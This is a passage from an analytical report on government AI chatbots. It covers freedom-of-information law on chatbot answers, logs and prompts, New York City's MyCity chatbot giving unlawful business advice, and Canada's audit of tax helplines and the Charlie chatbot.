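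Tribunals have applied the exemption fairly strictly. When someone asked which officials had changed a draft of the government's dossier on Iraqi weapons, the Cabinet Office replied with a link to a public inquiry's website. The tribunal found that the site held relevant evidence but not the information requested, and doubted that an authority could simply say the answer was somewhere on a large website. In another case, the tribunal rejected the argument that a council could refuse a request because a reasonable amount of the information was available elsewhere.

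An authority that answered a request with "ask our chatbot" would probably fail these tests. It can't show that a reply matches the request when the reply doesn't exist yet, and the model may leave out the part the person needs. A more direct objection is that, under section 21(3), information is not reasonably accessible merely because the authority itself will provide it on request, which is a fair description of what a chatbot does.

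The authority could try to rely on the exception in section 21(3) for material it makes available under its publication scheme, a formal list of what it publishes and how. The ICO describes such a scheme as a clear and structured mechanism and expects regular publication. Web pages fit that description much better than a chatbot whose answers vary.

Not every refusal has met the ICO's own standard. In November 2023 the ICO declined to list the parish councils that had received 20 or more of its decision notices since 2014, because the search function on its website returned 415 relevant notices. *Unreasonably accessible* (2024), a post on the information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, questions whether the exemption applied. The requester would have needed to sort hundreds of notices by council and count them, which is hard to reconcile with guidance that people should find the information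 "without a great deal of searching".

A link to the source works much better. In March 2025 someone asked DSIT for a copy of an earlier reply. DSIT's *Response: Copy of an FOI response about Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) relied on section 21 because that reply was already online. An official could sensibly use a chatbot to find such a page and then send the requester the link.

American agencies have less room to refuse requests. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the department had to release court decisions in its files even though the public could get them from the courts. The exception covers records that the agency itself has made available under subsection (a)(1) or (a)(2) of the Freedom of Information Act, and a chatbot that answers questions about a record does not publish it.

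### Must it publish what only the chatbot can find?

An authority might remove old guidance from its website's menus and search results but leave it in the chatbot's index. People could then receive answers based on a page they had no other way of finding.

Section 19 of the UK Freedom of Information Act requires authorities to adopt a publication scheme, state how they publish each class of information and follow the scheme. The ICO's model scheme has seven classes. If the guidance behind a chatbot's answer belongs to one of them, the authority must publish it by the route in its scheme, and the chatbot's paraphrase is not enough. Otherwise, the authority only has to disclose the guidance if someone requests it, and that person must first know or guess that it exists. A chatbot that links to its sources reduces the problem, but only for people who ask a question that the guidance covers.

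Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency can use an unpublished interpretation or staff manual against a member of the public only if that person had "actual and timely notice" of its terms. A benefits agency that kept an interpretation only in its chatbot's index would struggle to use it to refuse a claim. The agency might argue that the chatbot gave the claimant notice, but it would need to show that the answer the claimant received included the relevant terms.

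### The chatbot's own records

The ICO's May 2026 guidance confirms that the UK Act covers AI output that staff generate for work and the prompts they use. If a tool saves past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. Inaccurate output is not exempt. The guidance concerns tools that staff use, but a public chatbot's saved conversations are also recorded information.

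Suppliers complicate matters. An authority holds information that someone else keeps on its behalf, but not everything a contractor has. In one case that the ICO cites, a council did not hold the maintenance manual for a school because the developer kept it for its own purposes and the council could only look at it. Applied to a chatbot, the law would probably work out like this:

| Record | Does the authority hold it? | Likely objections |
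|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Yes, while the authority or its contractor keeps them | Users' personal data and the work of removing it |
| System prompt | Yes, if the authority wrote it or has a copy | Security, or a supplier's commercial interests |
| Test results | Yes for its own tests, but not for tests a supplier ran for itself and never shared | Commercial interests, or a plan to publish later |
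| Supplier contract | Yes | Prices and trade secrets |

The American test is similar. Under *Tax Analysts*, an agency must have created or obtained the record, and must control it when the request arrives. Exemptions cover confidential business information, internal deliberations and personal privacy.

An old British decision suggests that a system prompt is not exempt from disclosure just because it is a working part of software. In *British Transport Police Authority (Decision Notice)*, the Authority had refused to release an economic model it used to calculate policing costs, at first arguing that the model wasn't information it held. It dropped that argument, and the ICO rejected its commercial objection and ordered disclosure. A department could still argue that publishing a system prompt would help people manipulate the chatbot. This is plausible for some instructions, but much less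 so for a line telling the chatbot to use only official guidance.

Recent requests about government AI have had mixed results. The benefits department, DWP, withheld information about its AI tools because it planned to publish the information later on a government register of algorithms. The ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025) rejected that ground. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), a requester asked about the use of ChatGPT, and the ICO accepted that the Home Office probably held no relevant information.

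In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, asked HMRC how the team that checks claims for this relief used language models. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), HMRC first said that it held relevant information but was withholding it to protect tax collection. After Elsbury complained to the ICO, HMRC decided that it should have refused to confirm or deny holding any. The First-tier Tribunal ruled for Elsbury in 2025 and told HMRC to confirm or deny whether it held the information.

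### Peter Kyle's prompts

In January 2025 someone asked DSIT for the complete ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who had spoken publicly about using the tool in his job. DSIT refused on grounds of cost in its *Response: Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The export mixed personal and official use, and DSIT considered that it held only the official part. It said that converting the technical file and picking out that part would exceed the £600 limit for central government, which equals 24 hours of work.

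In its refusal, DSIT also gave the kind of help that the duty to assist is meant to produce. It said it could extract a plain text copy of the official prompts and answers within the limit if someone asked for that instead. It received a request in exactly those words the same day and released the text a month later.

DSIT's *Response: Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions with ChatGPT's full answers. Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on and which of them had the most listeners, why small and medium businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum. The answer about businesses gave ten reasons, including a lack of government support. The public could therefore read both the minister's question and the answer he received on a subject within his responsibilities. The release does not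 include the personal prompts or the technical data, and it has no dates, so a reader can't tell whether an answer came before or after a given decision.

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the release in New Scientist. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* contrasts it with earlier attempts to get ministers' search histories, which failed on the grounds that a search produces no new information. That distinction is weakening because search engines now write answers too.

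DSIT refused two later requests. One asked for the prompts that four other DSIT ministers had entered into ChatGPT and similar systems. DSIT's *Response: ChatGPT history for ministers in DSIT* (2025) said that it held relevant information but refused the request as vexatious, a term that can cover an honest request if answering it would be grossly burdensome. The other asked for all UK ministers' chatbot records, which DSIT's *Response: Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025) refused because of the cost. In a separate reply, DSIT said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. This doesn't necessarily contradict its statement that it held relevant information, because the first request also covered other AI systems.

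When an authority calls a request vexatious, the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Keith Kennaugh v The Information Commissioner* (2026) requires the ICO, and the lower tribunal on appeal, to decide for themselves whether it was.

### Washington's chat logs

The federal Act does not apply to American states and cities, which have their own access laws. Washington State's law covers any writing about the conduct of government that an agency has prepared, owned, used or retained. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* cites *Belenski v. Jefferson County*, a 2015 case in which a court found that automatic logs of staff internet use were public records. If those logs count, prompts that staff typed deliberately should qualify more easily.

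The reporter Nate Sanford asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett replied fastest and most fully, while Seattle released its logs in instalments. Sanford (2025) reports in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that staff had used the chatbot for spreadsheets, speeches, grant applications and policy documents. ChatGPT wrote an entire letter about police drones from a three-sentence prompt, and the mayor of Everett sent it to a member of Congress.

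Some of the logs concerned replies to residents. During heavy snow in February 2025, a Bellingham resident emailed the city to complain that nobody had ploughed her street. Sanford (2025) reports in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that a staff member pasted her email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that acknowledged her concerns but said crews had been out. The city added four words and sent the reply. She had already felt that nobody had read her email, and the log showed her how the city had produced its answer. None of the records Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although state guidance recommends labels.

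The logs also show that ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that doesn't exist. Staff caught most of the mistakes that Sanford found, so the logs are evidence of human review as well as unreliable output. If a city published only its final documents, the public would not see the chatbot's errors or the staff's corrections.

Records officers removed computer code for tracking homeless encampments, details of an open police investigation, and private information from personnel files and performance reviews. But many of the logs they released contained sensitive personal details that did not meet the legal threshold for redaction. A resident who emails a city about unpaid bills probably doesn't expect the message to turn up in a journalist's collection of chatbot logs. The disclosures were still useful. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* reports an investigation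 in Bellingham prompted by a follow-up story about an employee who allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one supplier.

The Australian government has since received similar requests. Its Department of Health lists one for the secretary's AI chat logs from February to April 2026.

### Logs that no longer exist

No elected official's chats appeared in the Bellingham and Everett releases. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so the conversations weren't saved. Washington law requires officials to keep most kinds of record, but Lund said this work was "transitory". She said she now makes sure to log in.

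Access laws give limited protection against this. The US Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) that the federal Freedom of Information Act does not oblige agencies to create or keep records. Other laws govern that. In the UK, the ICO tells authorities to move official AI-generated information into their main records system and set retention periods. Authorities may delete records on a normal schedule, but deleting one after a request to avoid disclosing it is a criminal offence. Information that remains on a backup still counts as held, though the cost of recovering it may justify a refusal.

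A short retention period protects the privacy of people who confide in a chatbot, but it makes it harder for anyone to prove later what the chatbot told them. The pensioner's best way to get her own conversation is to request her personal data under data protection law. But GOV.UK Chat may not be able to identify which conversation was hers, so she would be wise to take a screenshot.

Requests for other people's conversations could fail because of the amount of work needed to answer them. DSIT's refusal as vexatious relied on ICO guidance about large volumes of material with potentially exempt information scattered throughout, which describes a public chatbot's logs very well. Removing names is not a legal obstacle in itself, since the House of Lords ruled in 2008 that disguising figures to protect patients did not create new information. Someone investigating a chatbot would probably do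 better to ask for test results, error reports or a small sample of conversations from one week.

### AI on both sides of the request

Many requesters now use AI themselves. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) notes that government departments and agencies have received record numbers of requests. Scotland's information commissioner has also described unprecedented numbers, although he gave several causes (mySociety, *New ICO guidance*, 2026). The ICO says that AI-written requests can be long and repetitive and may cite decisions that don't exist. It treats them as valid if they satisfy section 8, and allows authorities to correct the mistakes politely. An authority may refuse repeated or disruptive requests, but not simply because AI wrote them.

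The ICO suggests that authorities use AI to sort incoming requests, search more records, draft replies in plain English and find material worth publishing in advance. It is more cautious about redaction, where staff need to be confident that a tool isn't wrongly removing information. That caution seems right, because a requester can often spot a bad summary by comparing it with the document, but can't see redacted text and may see no reason to complain.

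How the ICO handles the information requests it receives is less clear. It refused a request for its guidance and correspondence about using AI to answer such requests (ICO, *IC-433875-D8M3*, 2025). In March 2026 it released part of its data protection assessment of Microsoft Copilot (ICO, *IC-482829-L7T4*, 2026).

*Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reports that the ICO has also promised a resource to help public bodies buy AI tools. For public access, its most useful recommendation would be a contract term that gives the authority control of the logs, the system prompt and the supplier's test results. Without such a term, the records that explain a wrong answer may belong to the company that built the chatbot.

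## New York City's MyCity chatbot

From October 2023 until early 2026, New York City ran an information chatbot for business owners that sometimes advised them to break the law. For example, it said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Reporters exposed the errors five months after the launch, but the chatbot stayed online for another 22 months.

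### What the city promised

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a portal that Mayor Eric Adams had promised as a one-stop shop for city services. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) built it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, with help from outside contractors. The NYC Mayor's Office announced it on 16 October 2023 in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, promising "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, on topics that included complying with regulations and avoiding fines.

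Adams presented the chatbot as a replacement for reading those pages. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch, business owners could now ask it questions "rather than scan through Web page after Web page". The city also hoped to relieve 311, its telephone information line. Matthew Fraser, then the city's chief technology officer, later told the City Council that over 70% of calls to 311 need no agency action because the callers only want information (transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality*, 2024).

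The city took a precaution against false answers. Government Technology reported at the launch that the chatbot could draw only on material from the Department of Small Business Services.

### What the reporters asked

On 29 March 2024 the investigative newsroom The Markup published its tests of the chatbot jointly with two local newsrooms, Documented and The City. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2024) describes questions that a landlord, employer or restaurant owner might type, and compares the answers with the law. Rosalind Black, a housing specialist at Legal Services NYC, heard about the results and ran her own tests.

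Other journalists tried the chatbot over the following days, including Allen, in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, for Reuters, Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, for the Associated Press, and the magazine Entrepreneur. They found more errors:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Rule in force | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives | The Markup |
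| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, under state labour law | The Markup |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law | The Markup |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days | Rosalind Black |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 from 2024 | Reuters |
| Can an employer fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment? | Yes | No | Associated Press |
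| Must a shop display the full price including any card surcharge? | No | Yes, from February 2024 | Entrepreneur |

The chatbot also told the Associated Press that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites, as long as it assessed the damage and informed the customers.

The Markup repeated some questions because the answers varied. A reporter who asked about housing vouchers was once told, correctly, that landlords must accept them. Ten other staff members then asked the same question, and all got the wrong answer. The team found similar errors when it asked in other languages.

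The repeat test shows how little a single check can establish. An official who asked the voucher question once and happened to get the right answer would have had no reason to look further. Asking again wouldn't have helped a landlord much either, because the chatbot kept giving the wrong answer.

These tests show that the chatbot failed on basic questions within the subjects the city had advertised. They don't give an error rate, because the reporters chose questions on which a mistake would be serious and the published accounts don't include the number of questions it answered correctly.

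### Correct pages, wrong answers

The city had published the correct rule on vouchers. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's website, discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. But someone who asked the chatbot was likely to get the opposite answer.

The reply about tips best shows how this could happen. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces it in full. The chatbot cited a city page on payroll and tip reporting for the rule that employees must tell their employer about tips of $20 or more a month. It continued, "Therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion". The page covers reporting tips and doesn't address whether an employer may keep them. The model apparently started from a real rule and drew a conclusion that the rule doesn't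 support, so the answer cited a genuine official source but was poorly grounded in it.

A link to the source gives limited protection against this kind of error. An employer who followed it would have found a real city page about tips that didn't contradict the chatbot. To catch the error, she would have had to notice that the page didn't address her question.

In several of its other wrong answers, the chatbot said that no rule existed. It said that no regulation required businesses to accept cash, that there were no limits on residential rents, and that employers had no duty to tell staff about schedule changes. Its 2,000 pages from one department were not enough to establish that the whole city had no rule on a subject. The page on voucher discrimination, for example, may have belonged to another agency and never reached the chatbot's index. If so, restricting the sources excluded some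 of the law along with unreliable websites. The safe reply in such cases would have been that the chatbot had found nothing on the subject.

The $15 minimum wage could have come from an outdated page or from the model's training data, but neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Reuters' questions about the cause of the errors. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it was working with the city to make the answers accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation", which suggests they had not always been.

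The city had published at least some of the correct rules, and a person who requested the voucher page would have received accurate information. The chatbot's advice was wrong, and advice is the area where the law protects people least.

### "Trusted information" and the warnings

When The Markup ran its tests, the chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note added that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page suggested checking answers against the links provided, although the chatbot often gave none.

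OTI strengthened the warning within days of the story. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the page prominently called the chatbot "a beta product" whose answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete". The page also told users to double-check everything and not to treat the replies as "legal or professional advice".

The new warning was more honest, but it was hard to reconcile with the launch, when the city had offered help with complying with regulations and avoiding fines. Questions about those things are legal questions, so someone who obeyed the warning could hardly use the chatbot for its advertised purpose. Andrew Rigie, who represents the city's restaurants and bars, told Reuters that "it defeats the purpose" if he has to go back to his lawyers to check an answer.

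The model, meanwhile, seems to have had no access to the warning. When The Markup asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot replied that it could. A warning on the web page does nothing to the answers unless somebody also changes the system prompt or filters the replies. (Whether such a warning protects a public body in court is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

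### The city keeps it running

Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but refused to take it down, arguing that new technology needs real use to expose its faults. One of his advisers compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service. The argument has some merit, since no test before launch will cover every question people ask, but public trials work best when users can recognise a failure and report it. Drivers sent down a road that doesn't exist find out quickly, while an employer who wrongly keeps tips may not find out until a worker complains, after the worker has already lost the money.

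OTI said it expected to reduce inaccurate answers significantly "as soon as next week", according to a later version of the Reuters story carried by 21st Century Chronicle. In the summer of 2024 it replaced the chatbot's underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with GPT-4. Fraser described the change at a council hearing on 30 September 2024, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, said at the same hearing that people had received inaccurate information about permits and starting a business as recently as the week before.

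In March 2025 OTI added material from 311 to the chatbot, expanding its scope from business rules to city services in general. Both models are now long out of date. A current one would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about tips, but the index would still have gaps.

City auditors tested the expanded version in 2025 and reported their findings on 30 December in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). By then a common failure was refusing to answer. The auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, and the chatbot replied that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. A question about a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful reply, but "5 year old kid" did. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC"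 could also change the result.

The auditors reasonably worried about people with learning disabilities or limited English, who are more likely to use unusual wording. OTI's own review had found that the chatbot failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered. Five of those 23 were about childcare. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* describes a similar problem with phrasing in Britain.

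### Did thousands of people get accurate answers?

In March 2024, the city defended the chatbot mainly by saying that it had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". A city spokesperson also told Engadget that the site clearly marked the tool as a pilot and warned users of the risks (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). The statement included neither a count of correct answers nor a description of how anyone had checked them.

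At the council hearing, Fraser said that OTI had looked up every occasion when users had asked the questions in the news reports, and that there were very few beyond the reported cases. It isn't clear whether he meant few wrong answers or few people asking. If he meant the second, this shows only that the reporters had picked uncommon questions. Asked about testing before the launch, he mentioned substantial in-house testing, public reactions to the "look and feel", and testimonials from business owners (citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024)). The testimonials show that people liked the idea, but they aren't evidence that the answers were right.

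The New York City Comptroller's audit includes the full written reply from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). OTI reported 95–99% accuracy, almost no hallucinations, and negative feedback on about 2.25% of the chatbot's responses. It also said that staff reviewed the responses every week.

The auditors objected that OTI had calculated accuracy by dividing by the number of prompts it had recorded rather than the larger number of questions people asked. With the larger number, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. OTI had also left out answers that it classed as having "Room for Improvement". Its August report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had found them easily.

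The two sides disagreed even more about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction. Dividing the 50 negative ratings by 2,200 questions instead gives about 2.3%, so OTI's figure is probably based on much the same ratings. Neither percentage is a good measure of accuracy, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating and users who believe a false answer have no reason to be annoyed.

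The city's claim of thousands of accurate answers could well be true. Even by the auditors' lowest figure, most answers in August 2025 passed OTI's own review. But the city made the claim in March 2024, when the chatbot ran on an older model, so the 2025 figures can't confirm it. At about 1,100 questions a month, even 95% accuracy would mean roughly 55 wrong answers a month. An accuracy rate also counts all errors equally, though a wrong answer about evicting a tenant can do more harm than one about parking.

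### The closure and the cost

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. At a press conference that month, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a cut that would help close a $12 billion budget gap. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* (2026) dates the press conference to 28 January.

The chatbot went offline within about a week. An update dated 4 February in The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down. A message on its page said the beta test had ended and directed visitors to the city's main website. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

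Mamdani put the cost at "around half a million dollars" but didn't say whether this was an annual figure. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and The Markup could not establish the cost of maintaining it. Closing it may save much less than half a million dollars a year, and even half a million is about 0.004% of the budget gap.

The much larger figure of $100 million is for MyCity as a whole. New York Focus' *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025) had already found that contractors had invoiced more than that. The comptroller's auditors examined whether the portal made city services simpler to use and let the city track its agencies' performance. Besides the chatbot, the audit covered the childcare, jobs, benefits and business sites, contracts with about 50 suppliers, and project management from January 2022 to November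 2025. The auditors concluded that the city had managed MyCity poorly, and OTI rejected all seven of their recommendations.

One of the seven recommendations was to test the chatbot deliberately for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. OTI replied that it already did this, but the only evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which the auditors found had too little detail to assess.

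### Who could have corrected it

Outsiders (journalists, a housing specialist, business owners and readers who tried their own questions) found the errors that became public. OTI and the mayor, who had both defended the chatbot, had the power to correct them. The comptroller could recommend changes but evidently couldn't impose them. The council could question officials, as it did in September 2024, and pass laws.

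Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, told the council that Microsoft, the supplier, had treated the training data as "proprietary to the vendor" and that the financial terms of its contract were not public (*Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, 2024). Brennan is right that this weakens oversight, though the system prompt and the conversation logs would probably have explained the wrong answers better than the training data.

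Users could leave a comment, a star rating or a thumbs down. This feedback might improve later answers, but it didn't help anyone who had already acted on a wrong one. The city said it deleted conversations within 30 days, apart from its reviews, and Fraser told the council that it collected nothing that identified users (citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024)). This protected users' privacy, but it also meant OTI couldn't warn those who had received a false answer. The Markup found it hard to tell whether anyone had acted on the advice, and none of the reports on the case describes a user who received compensation.

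Many of the people at risk from the chatbot's wrong answers never used it. If an employer kept tips because of its answer, the waiter who lost the money had no idea that the employer had consulted the city. The waiter could still pursue the employer under labour law, but a feedback button was no use to someone who hadn't seen the reply.

This helps explain why the city took nearly two years to close the chatbot. No identified victim was pressing a claim, OTI's own figures looked good, and no outside body could order a correction. OTI also told the auditors in 2025 that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, so the chatbot never had to meet the standard of a finished service. The errors eventually led to its closure as a budget measure, after a member of Mamdani's transition team saw the reporting by The Markup and The City and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving.

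In 2025 the council passed a law to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would assess the risks of the city's automated tools and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. That process would have given people a way to complain about the voucher answer besides a feedback form. The law required the office to exist by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but in July City & State found no sign of the office.

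## The Canadian audit of tax helplines and the Charlie chatbot

Reporters in New York compared a chatbot's answers with the law. Canada's Auditor General, who examines federal bodies and reports to Parliament, tested both a chatbot and human staff at the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority. When auditors phoned the agency with general questions about individual taxes, they got accurate answers only 17% of the time. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of six questions correctly.

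### The test calls

The auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). They asked at most five questions, all of which an agent can answer without opening the caller's account, and judged the replies on accuracy and completeness.

| Subject | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
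| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The audit report doesn't list the questions or define accuracy or completeness. An answer could apparently be accurate without being complete, since more than half of the answers on benefits were rated accurate and only a third were rated complete. It is unclear how the auditors marked partly correct answers.

The auditors also listened to 153 recorded calls from the public, 51 on each subject. When callers asked about their own accounts, agents were accurate 93% of the time on individual taxes, 98% on benefits and 71% on business taxes. On general questions, the figures were 50%, 89% and 80%, respectively. The general-question percentages are consistent with groups of only 8, 9 and 10 calls, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest the auditors' own questions may have been harder than the ones people usually ask.

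### "50 calls out of 32 million"

Ministers preferred the agency's figures. Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, told MPs that a sample of 100,000 calls was better than one of 167 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2025). François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, objected that the auditors had looked at "50 calls out of 32 million", presumably meaning the calls about individual taxes (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2026).

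The uncertainty in the auditors' result depends on the size of their sample and very little on the total of 32 million calls. If the auditors made about 50 calls on individual taxes, the 95% range around their result (the true accuracy rates that fit it reasonably well) runs from about 9% to 30%. Even 30% would be a bad result for a tax helpline. A better objection is that the auditors used few questions, so a different choice could have changed the figure a lot.

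The agency's much larger sample has its own problems. About 80% of the calls that agents answer concern the caller's account, so a high overall average can hide poor answers to general questions. The agency's evaluators were also lenient, which a larger sample doesn't correct. When the auditors rechecked a sample of 51 evaluations, they found that the agency had rated every business tax call in it accurate and complete. The auditors judged 90% of those calls accurate and 50% complete, though these figures are consistent with a group of only ten calls. In one case, an evaluator had passed a call after checking only one answer, and the agent's other answers were wrong.

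Agents had little incentive to take time over an answer. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule counted for 45%.

### Six questions for Charlie

The auditors asked Charlie six questions, two on each subject, and judged two of its answers accurate. Other public AI tools answered five of the six accurately. The audit report doesn't name those tools or explain why it gives a single score for several of them.

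Charlie was a rule-based chatbot with scripted replies, not a language model (CFJC Today, *It's the first tax season since the CRA revamped its services*, 2026). Its failures are therefore not evidence against language models, and the tools that outperformed it were probably built on them. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told MPs that Charlie struggled with business questions because it contained only general information on personal income tax (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). Two of the six questions were about business taxes, so missing content probably explains part of its poor score.

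Six questions also prove very little. One standard way to calculate a 95% range from a small sample is Wilson's formula. If a share p of n answers is correct, the range is:

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

For Charlie, p is 0.33 and n is 6, which gives 0.40 ± 0.30, or roughly 10% to 70%. The same calculation gives 44% to 97% for the other tools, so the ranges overlap widely.

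If the other tools also got Charlie's two questions right, the results differed on three questions. Even if Charlie and the others were equally good, all three differences would favour the same side one time in four, which is the chance that three tossed coins all land the same way.

The press treated the result as more certain than that. The headline of *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) called the chatbot "wrong most of the time". This may have been true of Charlie, but six questions are too few to establish it, and by then the agency had moved to a different system.

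### The generative replacement

In February 2025, Canada Revenue Agency managers told the staff union that they would run a chatbot based on a language model alongside the existing one during the tax season (the Union of Taxation Employees' *Minutes of the Technological Change Sub-Committee Meeting* (2025)). The new chatbot launched in March as a test version. From April to August it answered more than 1.5 million questions, according to the agency's briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025).

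Nardi describes the November 2025 change as an upgrade of Charlie. More precisely, the agency expanded the newer chatbot on 7 November, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *100-day Service Improvement Plan*, and retired the old one. The agency planned to increase the newer chatbot's source material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, which would at least address the lack of business content.

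Charlie had cost more than $18 million since the 2018–19 financial year, including $13.67 million for salaries and $3.21 million for IT consultants. People had asked it over 18 million questions, so each answer cost about a dollar. That is cheap if the answers were useful, but the agency told Parliament that Charlie's measured accuracy had at one time been 70%.

The agency reported that the generative version was about 90% accurate in tests before release. It said it could not determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. But it doesn't need an exact number. If experts checked a random sample of 400 answers and found 90% correct, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points. The agency already reviews more than 100,000 phone calls a year, so it should easily be able to check 400 answers.

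No later accuracy figure for this chatbot seems to have appeared. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (February 2026) reports 92% accuracy for phone staff but gives no figure for the chatbot, which it recommends as a faster alternative. Canada.ca (2025) reports accuracy of 94% to 96.7% in trials of AI Answers, a separate, government-wide service.

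### Compared with the phone

Many Canadians who called the tax helplines were not getting a correct answer from an official. Of 32 million calls in 2024–25, only about 10 million reached an agent, after an average wait of 31 minutes. Critics often worry that government chatbots lower the standard of public information, but they usually compare them with a correct answer from an official. For someone who would otherwise have got a wrong answer or none, a chatbot that is right most of the time may well be an improvement.

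The generative chatbot's 90% and the staff's 17% are not directly comparable because they come from different examiners. The 90% is the agency's own figure, and it is close to the 87%-plus accuracy the agency had been reporting for its staff since 2019. In the auditors' tests, Charlie scored 33%, which falls between the staff's results on their best and worst subjects. Nobody seems to have tested the staff and the generative chatbot on the same questions.

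The public AI tools' results are the best evidence that language models could do better than the phone line. Even their lowest score, 44%, is slightly above the staff's average of 42% across the three subjects. The comparison is only suggestive, since the auditors may have asked the staff different questions.

AI experts quoted in CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) called it risky for the Canada Revenue Agency to turn to AI while its staff struggled to give accurate information. The risk is greatest if staff make mistakes because official guidance is unclear, since a chatbot that relies on the same guidance could make mistakes on the same questions.

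Comparing accuracy rates also leaves out how many people were affected. If the generative chatbot was 90% accurate in use, it gave about 150,000 wrong answers between April and August 2025. The phone line may have given more. Agents answered around 2 million general enquiries in 2024–25, and if half of their answers were wrong, that makes a million. But unlike a phone line, a chatbot isn't limited by staff time in how many people it can mislead.

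The agents' errors also followed a different pattern from Charlie's. The agency had about 4,500 agents, who presumably didn't all make the same mistakes, so a person who called twice might hear two different answers and realise that one was wrong. Asking Charlie again in the same words would produce the same scripted reply, so the repetition wouldn't expose an error. A language model can also repeat an error, as the New York chatbot did with housing vouchers.

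Repeated errors are at least easier to correct, because staff can rewrite a faulty script or web page once, whereas retraining thousands of agents takes time that the agency wasn't spending. In 2024–25, the agency reported spending more than 130,000 hours evaluating calls but only 2,200 hours on the coaching and training that followed, less than half an hour per agent.

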